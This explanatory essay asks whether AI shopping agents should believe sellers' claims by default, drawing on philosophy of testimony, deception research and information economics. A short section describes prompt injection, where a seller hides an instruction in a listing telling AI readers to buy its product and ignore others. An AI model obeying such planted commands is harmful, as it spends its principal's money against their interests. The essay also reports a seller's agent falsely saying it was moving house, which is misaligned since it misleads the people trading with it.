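# Whether AI agents should treat sellers' claims as truthful by default

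## What does it mean for a buying agent to believe a seller by default?

A buying agent is an AI system that chooses, negotiates or pays for goods or services on someone's behalf. It consists of a language model, which is a program that reads and writes text, with access to a web browser and often a means of payment. The agent reads product pages, compares offers, sometimes haggles, and then places an order or makes a recommendation to its user. It can't handle the product or try it out. Most of its information comes from the seller, so somebody has to decide how far the agent should trust the seller's claims before it has checked anything. *Default trust* is the policy of accepting a claim as true unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

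Shoppers can already use such agents in real shops. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026, and says it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). The sums are still small. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*); over the same days a year earlier, it processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds.

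### The parties to a purchase

A purchase through a buying agent involves three parties. The *principal* is the person or firm the agent acts for, who supplies the money and bears the consequences. The agent chooses what to buy. The *counterparty* is the seller or the seller's own AI agent. Muse, for example, can also sell a car for its user, as Revell noted in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (2026).

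A small market with agents on both sides has already run. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the company that makes the Claude models, 69 employees each got a Claude agent and $100 to spend, and the agents bought and sold the employees' belongings in an office chat channel for a week. Nobody signed off on the deals. The agents struck 186 of them, worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.)

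The sellers' agents in that market had never seen what they were selling. Each knew only what its principal had mentioned in an interview of less than ten minutes. One agent, arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its principal's dog, apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic guesses that the model had slipped into playing a person chatting online. So a counterparty can make a false statement without anyone intending to deceive, and the seller's good faith doesn't help a buyer who relies on that statement.

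A buying agent can also misunderstand what its own customer wants, which is a separate problem from believing the seller. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the customer left important requirements unsaid and the model had to ask about them. The models passed 57.2% of runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. Those failures are serious, but an agent could score perfectly on that test and still buy a laptop with a dead battery because the seller had called it new.

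### The laptop

Suppose a seller offers a refurbished laptop for $400 and advertises it as having a new battery. The laptop is worth $600 to the principal if the claim is true and $200 if it is false, where "worth" means the most the principal would willingly pay knowing the facts. Buying therefore gains the principal $200 if the claim is true and loses $200 if it is false. How sure the agent must be before it buys depends on those two amounts.

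The agent can mistakenly buy the laptop with the old battery or pass over the one with the new battery. Either mistake leaves the principal $200 worse off than the right choice would have. The principal will soon notice an old battery, but will never learn that the agent turned down a good laptop. Project Deal gives some reason to think that people miss losses of the second kind. Some participants got worse prices because a weaker model bargained for them, yet they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model.

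*Credulity* means accepting claims more readily than the evidence and the seller's incentives justify. One bad purchase doesn't show that an agent is credulous. If 95 in 100 advertisements that promise a new battery are true, an agent that accepts them will sometimes get an old one even though it judged well.

### What sellers claim

Sellers make different kinds of claims, and a policy that suits one kind can work badly for another. Suppose the laptop seller also states the laptop's weight, promises nine hours on a charge, says the refurbishing workshop pays fair wages, and calls the laptop an unbeatable companion for busy people.

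Economists call qualities that a buyer can check before buying *search* qualities. The laptop's weight is one, because the manufacturer publishes it, and so is the price, which appears again at the checkout before the agent pays. Battery life is an *experience* quality, because the principal can find out whether a charge lasts nine hours only by using the laptop. Fair wages are a *credence* quality, which the principal will probably never be able to check, because the laptop works the same whatever the workshop pays. The need for a car repair is also a credence quality, because a customer whose car runs well after the garage has replaced a part cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing.

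"Unbeatable companion" is a different kind of claim because no test could show it to be false. In a Project Deal listing for ping-pong balls, the seller's agent promised exactly 19 balls, which anyone can count, and called them "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", which nobody can dispute or confirm. The law in many places treats such vague praise more leniently than statements of fact. A buying agent can sensibly treat it as carrying almost no information about the product.

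Real listings usually mix these kinds of claim. Another agent in the same market offered a folding bike that was about ten years old, needed "a little TLC" and had "plenty of life left in it". The age is a plain fact, though hard to confirm over chat. The need for TLC is a mild admission against the seller's interest, since Anthropic itself describes the bike as broken. The claim about remaining life is closer to praise. An agent that accepts or rejects the whole description will get part of it wrong.

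Two more terms apply across these categories. A *verifiable claim* is one that the buyer or a third party can check at a known cost, before or after purchase. *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make and cannot be checked. The claim that the battery is new is verifiable, though awkward to check before purchase. Most laptops count how often the battery has charged, and the principal can read the count in a minute once the machine arrives. Before then, the agent can ask for a photograph of the count, but the photograph would also come from the seller.

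Whether a claim is checkable also depends on what the agent can reach. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop in which an agent chose from a single screenshot of eight products, with prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags, and no further page to open. An agent in that position can't check any claim, even a product's weight. Yet when a second AI system rewrote a product's description to attract AI buyers, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping. These were 2025 models in an artificial shop, so the size of the effect may not carry over. An agent with a browser and some time can check much more, and can check some claims more easily than a person can, since it can look up forty specification sheets with little effort.

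### Four things "believing" can mean

People mean four different things when they say that an agent "believed" a seller. Each is either something the agent does or a number that a tester can ask it for, so none of them requires settling whether a language model has beliefs in the way a person does.

- **Raising its estimate.** Before reading the advertisement the agent puts the chance of a new battery at, say, 30%. Afterwards it puts it at 70%.
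- **Acting on the claim.** The agent buys the laptop, or bids more for it, because of what the seller wrote about the battery.
- **Repeating it as fact.** The agent reports to the principal that the laptop has a new battery, where it could have reported that the seller advertises one.
- **Not checking.** The agent leaves the charge count alone and spends its effort elsewhere.

How likely an agent thinks a claim is to be true often doesn't determine whether it buys the product or checks the claim. An agent may think the battery claim is quite likely true but not buy because another laptop is better value, or doubt the claim and buy anyway because the shop offers free returns. It may check a claim it is nearly certain of because checking takes only a few seconds, or skip checking one it strongly doubts because an independent inspection would cost more than the laptop could save. An agent's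 purchases are therefore rather weak evidence of its estimate, and an agent that voices doubts when asked may still buy.

Which of them matters most depends on who makes the final decision. In Project Deal the agents closed the deals themselves, so acting on the claim was what cost or saved money. With Muse in the United Kingdom, the user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). This approval is a safeguard against a credulous agent if the agent passes on where its information came from. A user who reads "new battery, $400" and taps approve has relied on the seller without knowing it. If the message had read "the seller advertises a new battery; I haven't confirmed it", the user could have asked for the charge count.

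Instructions to disclose gaps in information don't necessarily cover false claims. Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to mention any missing or unclear information and explain how it had affected the choice. A false claim about a battery is neither missing nor unclear, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still pass the claim along without comment.

### Disregarding a claim and disbelieving it

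An agent that does not accept a seller's claim can either *disregard* it, leaving its earlier estimate unchanged, or *disbelieve* it, treating the claim as false.

The agent's estimate before it reads the advertisement depends on the *base rate*, the share of comparable offers for which the claim is true. Suppose eight in ten refurbished laptops of this model and price have new batteries. An agent that distrusts the seller might disregard the advertisement, in which case it still thinks a new battery is quite likely and has good reason to buy. It might instead disbelieve the advertisement, conclude that the battery is old, and decide not to buy.

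Disbelief is also harder to justify than disregard. It treats the seller's statement as evidence against itself, which is reasonable only if sellers with old batteries advertise new ones *more* often than sellers with new batteries do. This may happen in parts of some markets. Counterfeiters, for example, might stress that their goods are genuine while honest shops don't think to mention it. But a seller who has just paid for a new battery has every reason to say so. If every seller makes the claim, true or not, it gives the agent no information and the agent should disregard it. Much everyday talk of "not trusting" sellers doesn't distinguish disbelief from disregard, and an agent told simply to be sceptical may do either.

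### Claims and instructions

A seller can also hide a command in a listing, such as an instruction for any AI system reading the page to buy this product and ignore the others. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and Anthropic lists it among the dangers of agent-run markets. It is fairly clear that the agent should obey its principal rather than the seller. But a claim that a battery is new is not a command, so even an agent with a perfect defence against hidden commands must still form a view on whether the claim is true.

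### The possible stances

Whoever builds or instructs a buying agent has broadly four policies to choose from.

1. **Believe unless given a reason not to.** This is default trust. The agent treats the battery as new unless something specific tells against it, such as a photograph of a worn casing or a string of complaints about the shop.
2. **Disbelieve unless shown.** The agent treats the battery as old until it has a charge count or some other proof. A milder version only disregards the claim in the meantime.
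3. **Judge claim by claim.** The agent weighs who is speaking and what they are asserting, and may accept the weight of the laptop while doubting the battery. *Vigilance* is the name for doing this well: accepting the claims that deserve it and rejecting those that don't, by weighing both source and content.
4. **Check whatever can be checked.** The agent looks things up wherever it can. This takes time and sometimes money, and it gives no guidance about the fair wages.

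These policies can be combined. An agent might check the claims that are easy to verify, then trust an established shop on the rest but demand proof from an unknown one. The same policy also doesn't have to cover all four kinds of believing. A principal could let the agent act on unchecked claims for purchases under $20 but forbid it to repeat them as fact.

Much of the disagreement between the stances is about what counts as a reason for doubt. The laptop seller gains from the battery claim whether or not it is true. If that alone is a specific reason to doubt the seller, default trust never applies to sellers, because they are all in the same position. If it isn't, an agent with default trust will initially trust the advertisement as much as it would trust a remark from a neighbour who owns the same laptop and has nothing to sell.

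## Is anyone entitled to believe what they are told without checking it?

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. Since the eighteenth century they have disagreed about what entitles a hearer to believe it. Some hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to, while others hold that the hearer first needs a reason to think the speaker reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes the first view as placing a light burden on the hearer and the second as placing a heavy one.

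Neither camp thinks people could manage without testimony. David Hume, the best-known figure on the demanding side, wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018).

### Believing unless there is a reason not to

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that God had given people two dispositions: a tendency to speak the truth, which he called the *principle of veracity*, and a tendency to believe what others tell them, which he called the *principle of credulity*. (He meant no criticism by "credulity".) In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he argued that people don't learn to trust from experience. If they did, trust would be weakest in children and grow with age, but children trust most, and experience teaches them to hold back. He also thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth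 a hundred times for each lie.

C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, revived Reid's side in *Testimony* (1992) by asking how anyone could check testimony in general. Few people have watched a birth or traced the circulation of the blood, yet everyone accepts others' accounts of them. Appealing to the experience of mankind doesn't help, because each person knows about that experience mostly from more reports. Coady also argued that a community whose members usually spoke falsely couldn't keep a common language, since no newcomer could work out what the words meant.

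The argument about language is not much help with the laptop. At most, it shows that English speakers must say true things fairly often. English would survive even if every anonymous seller of refurbished laptops lied about the battery.

The best-known modern statement of default trust is in the philosopher Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993). Under his *acceptance principle*, a person is entitled to accept anything that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016) sets out Burge's argument in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*. An intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it. Rational beings have mostly true beliefs because they perceive, remember and reason. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, other things being equal.

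The weak point is that a rational being can have excellent reasons to lie. Burge answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, so even a shrewd lie puts one function of reason in conflict with another. On his view, a hearer with no special reason to suspect that private interests are influencing what the speaker says may presume that the speaker is sincere.

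Graham accepts the principle but doubts that reason alone can support it. Something can have a function without usually fulfilling it. Camouflage, for example, has the function of hiding an animal, but predators may still eat most of the animals that have it. Many reports also rest on perception, which Burge himself came to think is not inherently reliable. Graham's last objection, which matters most for sellers, is that telling someone something is an action, and people choose their actions for practical reasons. Reason may well have the function of giving the truth to the person reasoning without also having the function of passing it on to others.

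Graham still thinks that speakers are usually sincere. But if he is right about why, their sincerity depends on how people happen to live together, so speakers can be usually sincere in a village but not in a particular online market.

Burge's principle also protects buyers less than they might hope. As Graham reads him, a hearer who is among liars but has no sign of it is still entitled to believe them. So an agent that pays $400 to a fake shop that looks exactly like a real one may have been fully entitled to believe the shop, even though its principal has lost the money. Philosophers in this dispute mostly want to know when a belief is justified or counts as knowledge, but someone buying a laptop also wants to know how often such beliefs turn out false.

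### Needing a reason to trust

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts, so the strength of the belief should vary with the circumstances. His grounds for suspicion, which would also serve shoppers quite well, include witnesses who contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, "have an interest in what they affirm", or speak hesitantly or too vehemently.

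Modern versions of this view are stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates it, the hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. A buying agent could hardly ever meet that condition, because whatever a language model knows about shops, brands and batteries came from text that other people wrote. Customer reviews and the manufacturer's specification sheet are also testimony.

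The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker accepts in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that nobody can justify all testimony at once without relying on some of it, but she argues that nobody needs to. A hearer needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, and those grounds mustn't come from the speaker. An agent buying a laptop could follow this rule by counting other customers' reviews, provided that the seller didn't write them, and disregarding a banner on the seller's own page that reads "trusted since 2009".

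Fricker argues against the idea that a hearer may presume any speaker trustworthy without making any assessment, which she calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Defenders of the idea reason that people often gain knowledge from what others tell them but generally have no independent way of confirming that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to presume it. Fricker replies that hearers often can judge this. To be trustworthy about a particular statement, a speaker must be sincere and competent, meaning in a position to get the matter right, and she thinks hearers can often assess both.

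Fricker holds that a hearer has to *monitor* the speaker, meaning that the hearer would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. This doesn't require vetting every stranger who tells someone the time. While monitoring, a hearer may take a speaker to be sincere if no sign of deceit appears. A hearer may also assume the speaker is competent on everyday matters, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast, but needs to know something about the speaker on harder subjects. People rightly check more when a mistake would be serious.

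The laptop's seller may not be competent to say whether the battery is new. A workshop that fitted the battery knows, but a reseller may only be repeating what the workshop said, and a seller's AI agent with a ten-minute briefing, like those in Project Deal, may know even less. Sincerity is harder to judge. Fricker expects hearers to catch insincerity largely from tone and manner, and a product page has neither. An agent would have to monitor other things, such as photographs that don't match the description or a seller's account opened last week.

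Fricker also gives a rule against blind trust. If a significant percentage of things of one kind lack some feature, nobody should infer that a thing has the feature merely because it is of that kind. So if a significant percentage of claims about batteries are false, a claim alone doesn't justify believing it. The rule works for yes-or-no beliefs, but less well for a buyer who can be 90% confident and act on that. Fricker notes that a fuller account would include degrees of belief.

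Fricker's position may not be very different from Burge's. She considers a softened right to trust, under which the hearer must stay alert for anything that raises a doubt, and concludes that staying alert in this way hardly differs from assessing the speaker. The remaining dispute is whether the hearer has to do any work before believing. In software, this is a design choice. The agent either examines the seller before relying on the battery claim, or relies on the claim and reconsiders only if something raises a doubt.

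### Some reasons, and someone's word

Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, tests default trust with a case in which there is no evidence either way. A man walking in a forest sees an alien drop a book. It appears to be a diary in English, and it reports that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. The man knows nothing about these aliens, so he can't tell whether they are truthful, whether the book is a diary or a novel, or even whether its "English" means what his does. He has no reason to disbelieve what it says, but believing it would be odd.

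An unfamiliar shop with no reviews and a well-written page is in much the same position as the diary. In *Learning from Words*, Lackey (2008) takes a middle view that she calls dualism. The hearer needs at least some positive reasons for trust, but Lackey agrees with Reid that testimony can't be reduced to an inference from other evidence, so those reasons don't supply all of the justification. The speaker's statement must also be reliable. An agent might have a modest reason to trust the laptop seller, such as a marketplace that expels dishonest shops. If the seller only guessed that the battery was new, the agent has acted sensibly but still doesn't know that it is new, even if the guess was correct.

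In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. A photograph of the laptop's charge count is evidence whatever the seller meant by posting it, whereas the words "new battery" give the buyer a reason because the seller has vouched for them.

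Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, compares an assurance to a guarantee or promise of truth, and asks why it should provide any reason for belief when speakers lie or lack the authority to back up what they say. He answers that the reason depends on trust. A seller's assurance therefore gives little reason for belief to a buyer who has no reason to trust the seller.

Moran's idea suggests asking who has given their word about the laptop. A named shop that will have to deal with the customer afterwards has taken on real responsibility. It is less clear who vouched for the Project Deal agent's remark that it had been moving house, since the employee hadn't said it and it couldn't be true of the model. A buying agent that relies on assurances needs to know whether the seller accepts responsibility for what the seller's software writes. The same applies to the buying agent's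 own report, since an agent that repeats the battery claim as fact gives the principal an assurance it is in no position to give.

### Does wanting the sale count as a reason for doubt?

If a seller's interest in the sale is enough to raise doubt about its claims, both camps advise against relying on them without a reason to trust that particular seller.

There is a good case that a seller's interest in the sale is enough to remove the entitlement to believe the seller without checking. Hume listed a witness's interest among the grounds for suspicion. Burge's presumption of sincerity covers hearers who have no special reason to suspect private interests, and a seller's interest is obvious. But the answer depends on how strong a reason for doubt must be to override default trust. Fricker distinguishes circumstances that are strong evidence against a speaker's trustworthiness from circumstances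 that only stop the hearer taking it for granted. An interest in the sale surely belongs to the second kind. It isn't evidence that the seller's claim is false, so it can justify disregarding the claim but not disbelieving it. A defender of default trust who makes exceptions only for strong evidence of untrustworthiness would still believe the seller.

That defender can also point to ordinary commerce. People ask a baker whether the bread contains nuts, and they act on the answer. Almost everyone who speaks wants something, or as Graham puts it, the speaker had to want to speak up. If wanting to be believed were enough to rule out trust, nobody could take the word of a job applicant, or of a friend who wants company at a particular restaurant.

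The baker's case shows that the objection to sellers is too broad. The baker gains from selling the bread but stands to lose badly from a lie about nuts, so wanting to make a sale doesn't always give a seller a reason to lie. A laptop seller who will never hear from the buyer again may gain from lying, but has little to gain by misstating the machine's weight. Buyers should worry about what the seller gains from a false claim, which varies by seller and by claim.

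It is much less clear whether the bread example supports Reid or Fricker. Fricker could say that the customer has plenty of reasons to trust the baker, including a fixed address and neighbours who would hear about a poisoning. A follower of Reid could say that the customer simply believed the baker and would think of those reasons only if someone asked. Commerce does show that people can deal successfully with self-interested speakers who stand to lose something by lying.

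Part of the case for trusting people is moral, and that part applies poorly to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Kant on which people have a duty not to distrust one another, because disbelief treats the speaker as a suspect. A shopkeeper might reasonably resent a customer who demanded proof of every remark, but an automated request for a photograph of the charge count hardly seems insulting.

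In practice, the camps disagree mainly about sellers the agent knows nothing about. Fricker and Lackey seem to have the stronger position here, because the agent can usually find out something with little effort, and because sellers in such sales stand to gain from lying often enough to make blind acceptance hard to defend. The disagreement may have little practical effect, since an agent that merely disregards the advertisement may still buy the laptop if the base rate is high enough.

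### Vigilance

People depend on others for most of their information, but others sometimes benefit from misleading them. In the psychology paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that communication could hardly have lasted under those conditions unless people had ways of judging what they hear. They call these abilities *epistemic vigilance*.

Whether to believe a claim depends partly on its source. A reliable informant must be competent and must also mean well towards this particular audience, and both can change with the topic and the occasion. Their example is a woman called Joan, whom people can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Joan knows just as much about prints when she is selling one, but her reasons for speaking are different, so a buyer who considered only her expertise would trust her too much.

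The rest concerns content. To understand a statement, a hearer has to recall related knowledge, which can also show that the statement doesn't fit. The hearer can then reject the statement, or revise the earlier belief if the source has enough authority. A hearer who is confident of both the statement and the earlier belief has to think harder about which to give up. In the laptop listing, a reader can notice that "new battery" seems inconsistent with "best kept plugged in" without knowing anything about the seller.

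Vigilance is different from distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide with them, but they also pay some attention to where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and more when somebody staggers or runs. Someone who refused to walk near other people would be distrustful, while walking with closed eyes would be blind trust. Sperber and colleagues argue that people can trust one another in the street because nearly everyone is watching.

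This leads to their main objection to default trust. Its defenders say that people believe what they hear until circumstances call for scrutiny, but people can't recognise those circumstances unless they are already paying attention. A buying agent that examines a seller only after a warning sign must still check every listing for warning signs, including the honest ones.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who argued in the early 1990s that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. In one experiment, participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. The experimenters sometimes distracted them while the signal appeared. Participants later tended to remember false sentences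 as true if they had been distracted during the signal, as we would expect if acceptance is automatic.

Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. They point to a 2005 experiment in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used a similar method with statements like "Patrick is a good father", whose falsehood would tell the participants a good deal about Patrick, and found that automatic acceptance disappeared. A claim about a battery is much more like the statement about Patrick if it determines whether $400 is well spent.

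Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, election campaigns and advertising change far fewer minds than people imagine, and that people give more weight to their own opinions than to those of others who know better. On his account, they make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. He prefers the term *open vigilance* because the same abilities that help people reject falsehoods also let them accept surprising truths from a source that has earned their trust. His case is strongest for attempts to change beliefs that people already hold. A shopper usually has no prior opinion about the battery in a stranger's laptop, so this resistance would offer little protection.

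### How well people detect lies

Timothy Levine, who studies communication, argues in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people believe what they are told by default, and that most of the time it doesn't occur to them that a speaker might be lying. They may start to suspect a lie if they notice a motive for lying or a dishonest manner, find that the story contradicts itself or the known facts, or are warned by someone else. Levine thinks this default serves people well, because most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Under his theory, the default applies to sellers too, but people often abandon it with them because a seller's motive for lying is so easy to see.

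People are bad at spotting lies, even when they try. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Training doesn't help much, and Sperber and colleagues note that adults have trouble even when the liars are three years old.

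These results are a problem for Fricker, because monitoring a speaker's manner can hardly be what entitles people to believe if it works barely better than guessing. But most of the experiments showed judges only a stranger on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people know who is speaking and what that person stands to gain. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie in their own lives, most described something they learned later from another person or from physical evidence, and few mentioned the liar's manner. So a buying agent loses little by never seeing the seller's face, and it would learn more from a charge count.

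The 54% figure also depends on how experimenters set up the test. Most of them use equal numbers of lies and truths, and judges who lean towards belief do better on truths. Park and Levine (2001) showed in *A Probability Model of Accuracy in Deception Detection Experiments* that overall accuracy should therefore rise in a straight line with the share of honest messages:

accuracy = (share honest × proportion of true messages accepted) + (share dishonest × proportion of false messages rejected)

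When Levine, Park and colleagues later varied the share of honest messages in an experiment, accuracy rose much as the formula predicts.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true messages and 65% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 messages are true, the judge correctly accepts 720 of them and correctly rejects 35 of the 100 false ones, for 755 right answers. If only 500 are true, a judge with the same skill accepts 400 of them and rejects 175 of the 500 false ones, for 575 right answers.

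| | 90% honest | 50% honest |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from this judge | 75.5% | 57.5% |
| Right answers from accepting everything | 90% | 50% |
| Accepted messages that are true | 92% | 55% |
| Rejected messages that are true | 84% | 36% |

At 90% honesty, the judge would do better to believe everything. Even the messages the judge labels false are true 84% of the time, because the judge's weak ability to tell true from false can't outweigh how common truth is. At 50% honesty, judging helps a little. By the same formula, this judge gets more answers right than either blanket policy only when between about 45% and 64% of messages are honest. Below that range, rejecting everything works better, and above it, accepting everything does.

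The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is true of the laptop, where either one costs $200. It also assumes that the judge's acceptance rates stay the same whatever the share of honest messages. A judge who met many lies would probably become more suspicious, but only if told which messages were lies.

### Are most sellers' claims true?

Reid's hundred truths for every lie, Fricker's default of sincerity and the success of the judge who accepts everything all depend on most statements being honest. Fricker says her defaults hold only in a community where nearly everyone who seems sincere is sincere, and she sees no guarantee that every community is like that.

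How often sellers tell the truth depends on what they are selling as well as on their character. People mostly lie when the truth gets in the way of something they want, and a seller whose laptop really has a new battery has no need to. Suppose that every seller with a new battery advertises it and that half of the sellers with old batteries falsely do the same. If 80 laptops in 100 have new batteries, 80 advertisements will be true and 10 false, so 89% are true. If only 30 in 100 have new batteries, 30 will be true and 35 false, so 46% are true. Default trust therefore works in the first market and fails in the second, even though sellers are equally willing to lie in both.

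The record of human conversation is also a poor guide here because even a prolific liar who talks to people one at a time reaches a limited number of them, while a false listing can reach every buying agent that searches for a laptop. A market in which nearly all the sellers are honest may therefore still show its buyers many false claims. An agent that ranks offers by how good they sound can make this worse. It will tend to put false promises near the top, because a seller who is making things up can promise whatever the buyer wants.

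Human shoppers also differ from one another, so a line that fools one may strike the next as absurd, and a seller can't easily predict which. But thousands of buying agents may run on the same model with the same instructions. A seller can try different wordings on a single copy, keep whichever works, and expect it to work on most of the others. Allouah and colleagues have already shown that rewriting a description for AI buyers can raise a product's share of purchases without lying. Sperber and colleagues suggest that much of the honesty in human communication exists because listeners are vigilant. Sellers who have found wording that gets past every copy of an agent no longer face that restraint.

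Because the agents are all alike, they could also make things harder for a dishonest seller. If one copy buys the laptop and its principal reports an old battery, the company that runs the agents can warn all the others the same day. Human shoppers have never been able to share a warning so completely. But somebody has to collect the reports and connect them to the original claim, and there will be no reports about false claims that buyers never discover, such as one about the workshop's fair wages.

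## When does a seller with something to gain tell the truth?

Sellers have more reason to lie when buyers are easy to fool and when the penalty for getting caught is small. Economists have studied both conditions since about 1970, mostly with small models in which the seller knows the product's quality, the buyer doesn't, and each tries to get the best outcome for themselves. These models leave out most of what happens in a real shop, but they show fairly clearly which claims a self-interested seller has reason to make honestly.

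### What happens when nobody believes anyone

Akerlof (1970) argued in *The Market for "Lemons"* that a new car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom because owners quickly learn whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", while buyers can't tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, and people with good cars would rather keep them.

The same thing can happen with laptops. Suppose owners of laptops with new batteries won't sell for less than $350, while owners of laptops with old batteries will take $100. As before, the buyer values the two kinds at $600 and $200, so every laptop is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

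If half the batteries are new and the buyer disregards the advertisements, a laptop is worth $400 to the buyer on average, which is enough for owners of both good and bad laptops to sell. If only 30% are new, the average is $320, so the owners of good laptops withdraw and the buyer will pay no more than $200 for what is left. The owners of good laptops withdraw whenever the share of new batteries is below 37.5%. A buyer who disbelieves every advertisement offers at most $200 and gets no good laptops in either market. Every laptop this buyer gets will have an old battery, so the distrust will seem justified.

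Akerlof's own example is more extreme. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, owners of cars above 0.75 won't sell either, and the remaining cars are worth about 0.56 to a buyer on average. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth at most three quarters of it to buyers. So no cars are sold, even though each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

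Akerlof concluded that dishonesty cheats buyers out of money and also prevents honest sales. In the laptop market, each good machine that goes unsold means a loss of $250, the difference between $600 and $350.

### Talk that costs nothing

The owner of a good laptop can't convince buyers just by saying that it is good. If buyers believed any seller who wrote "mine is the best", every seller would write it, including those with the worst laptops. Buyers would then learn nothing from the claim, even though some sellers would be telling the truth.

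*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens when the two sides' interests partly overlap. For example, a computer shop might be able to tell from a customer's habits how much storage the customer needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1,000 gigabytes. The customer wants to buy exactly that amount. The shop wants to sell 100 gigabytes more, but not much more than that, because customers who overspend badly return the machine.

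Exact figures won't work, because if customers believed them, the shop would add 100 gigabytes to each. Customers would learn to subtract 100, and the shop would then add more. But the shop can honestly say whether someone is a light or a heavy user, if "light" means a need below 300 gigabytes. A customer who hears "light" buys 150, the middle of that range, and one who hears "heavy" buys 650. For a customer who needs 250, the shop would like to sell 350. Since 350 is closer to 150 than to 650, the shop does best by truthfully saying "light". The line falls at 300 because the shop would like to sell a customer with that need 400, which is halfway between 150 and 650.

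Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the better-informed side in this sort of communication always reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, it can reveal more as the two sides' interests come closer. The shop could credibly distinguish seven levels of need if it wanted to sell only 10 extra gigabytes, but not even two if it wanted to sell 250 extra or more.

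A buying agent can therefore learn something even from seller's advice that it can't check. A shop that earns the same profit on two laptops has little reason to mislead anyone about which is better for a frequent traveller. The same shop's praise for its whole range is nearly useless as evidence. The agent can ask itself what the seller would have said if the opposite were true. A seller who will face no consequences for lying would say "new battery" even if the battery were old.

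### Proof, and what silence means

Sellers can often back their claims with evidence. Someone selling a laptop, for example, can post its own reading of how much charge the battery holds compared with when it was new. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments that sellers who can prove such facts will reveal even mediocre ones, even if no law requires it.

Suppose five sellers have batteries that hold 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of their original charge. Each can post the true reading or stay silent, but can't post a false one.

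1. If nobody posts a reading, the buyer expects the average, 80%. The sellers with 90% and 100% gain by posting theirs.
2. The silent sellers are now those with 60%, 70% and 80%, so the buyer expects 70% from silence. The seller with 80% gains by posting.
3. Silence now means either 60% or 70%, an average of 65%, so the seller with 70% posts as well.
4. Only the seller with 60% is left, and the buyer can infer that reading from the silence.

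*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman on commission who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. The buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom shows that the buyer will assume the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, an attitude he calls "extreme skepticism", and that the salesman responds by revealing everything relevant. The buyer treats vague statements the same way. If a seller will say only that a battery holds "at least 70%", the buyer should assume 70%, because a seller with a reading of 85% would have said so.

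This kind of scepticism helps honest sellers. Disbelieving everyone's words drives good laptops off the market, but doubting sellers who could easily show proof and don't gives the owners of good laptops a way to stand out. The argument does depend on quite a few assumptions:

- Sellers can stay silent or be vague, but they can't lie. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might ensure this. An edited screenshot of the battery reading would defeat it.
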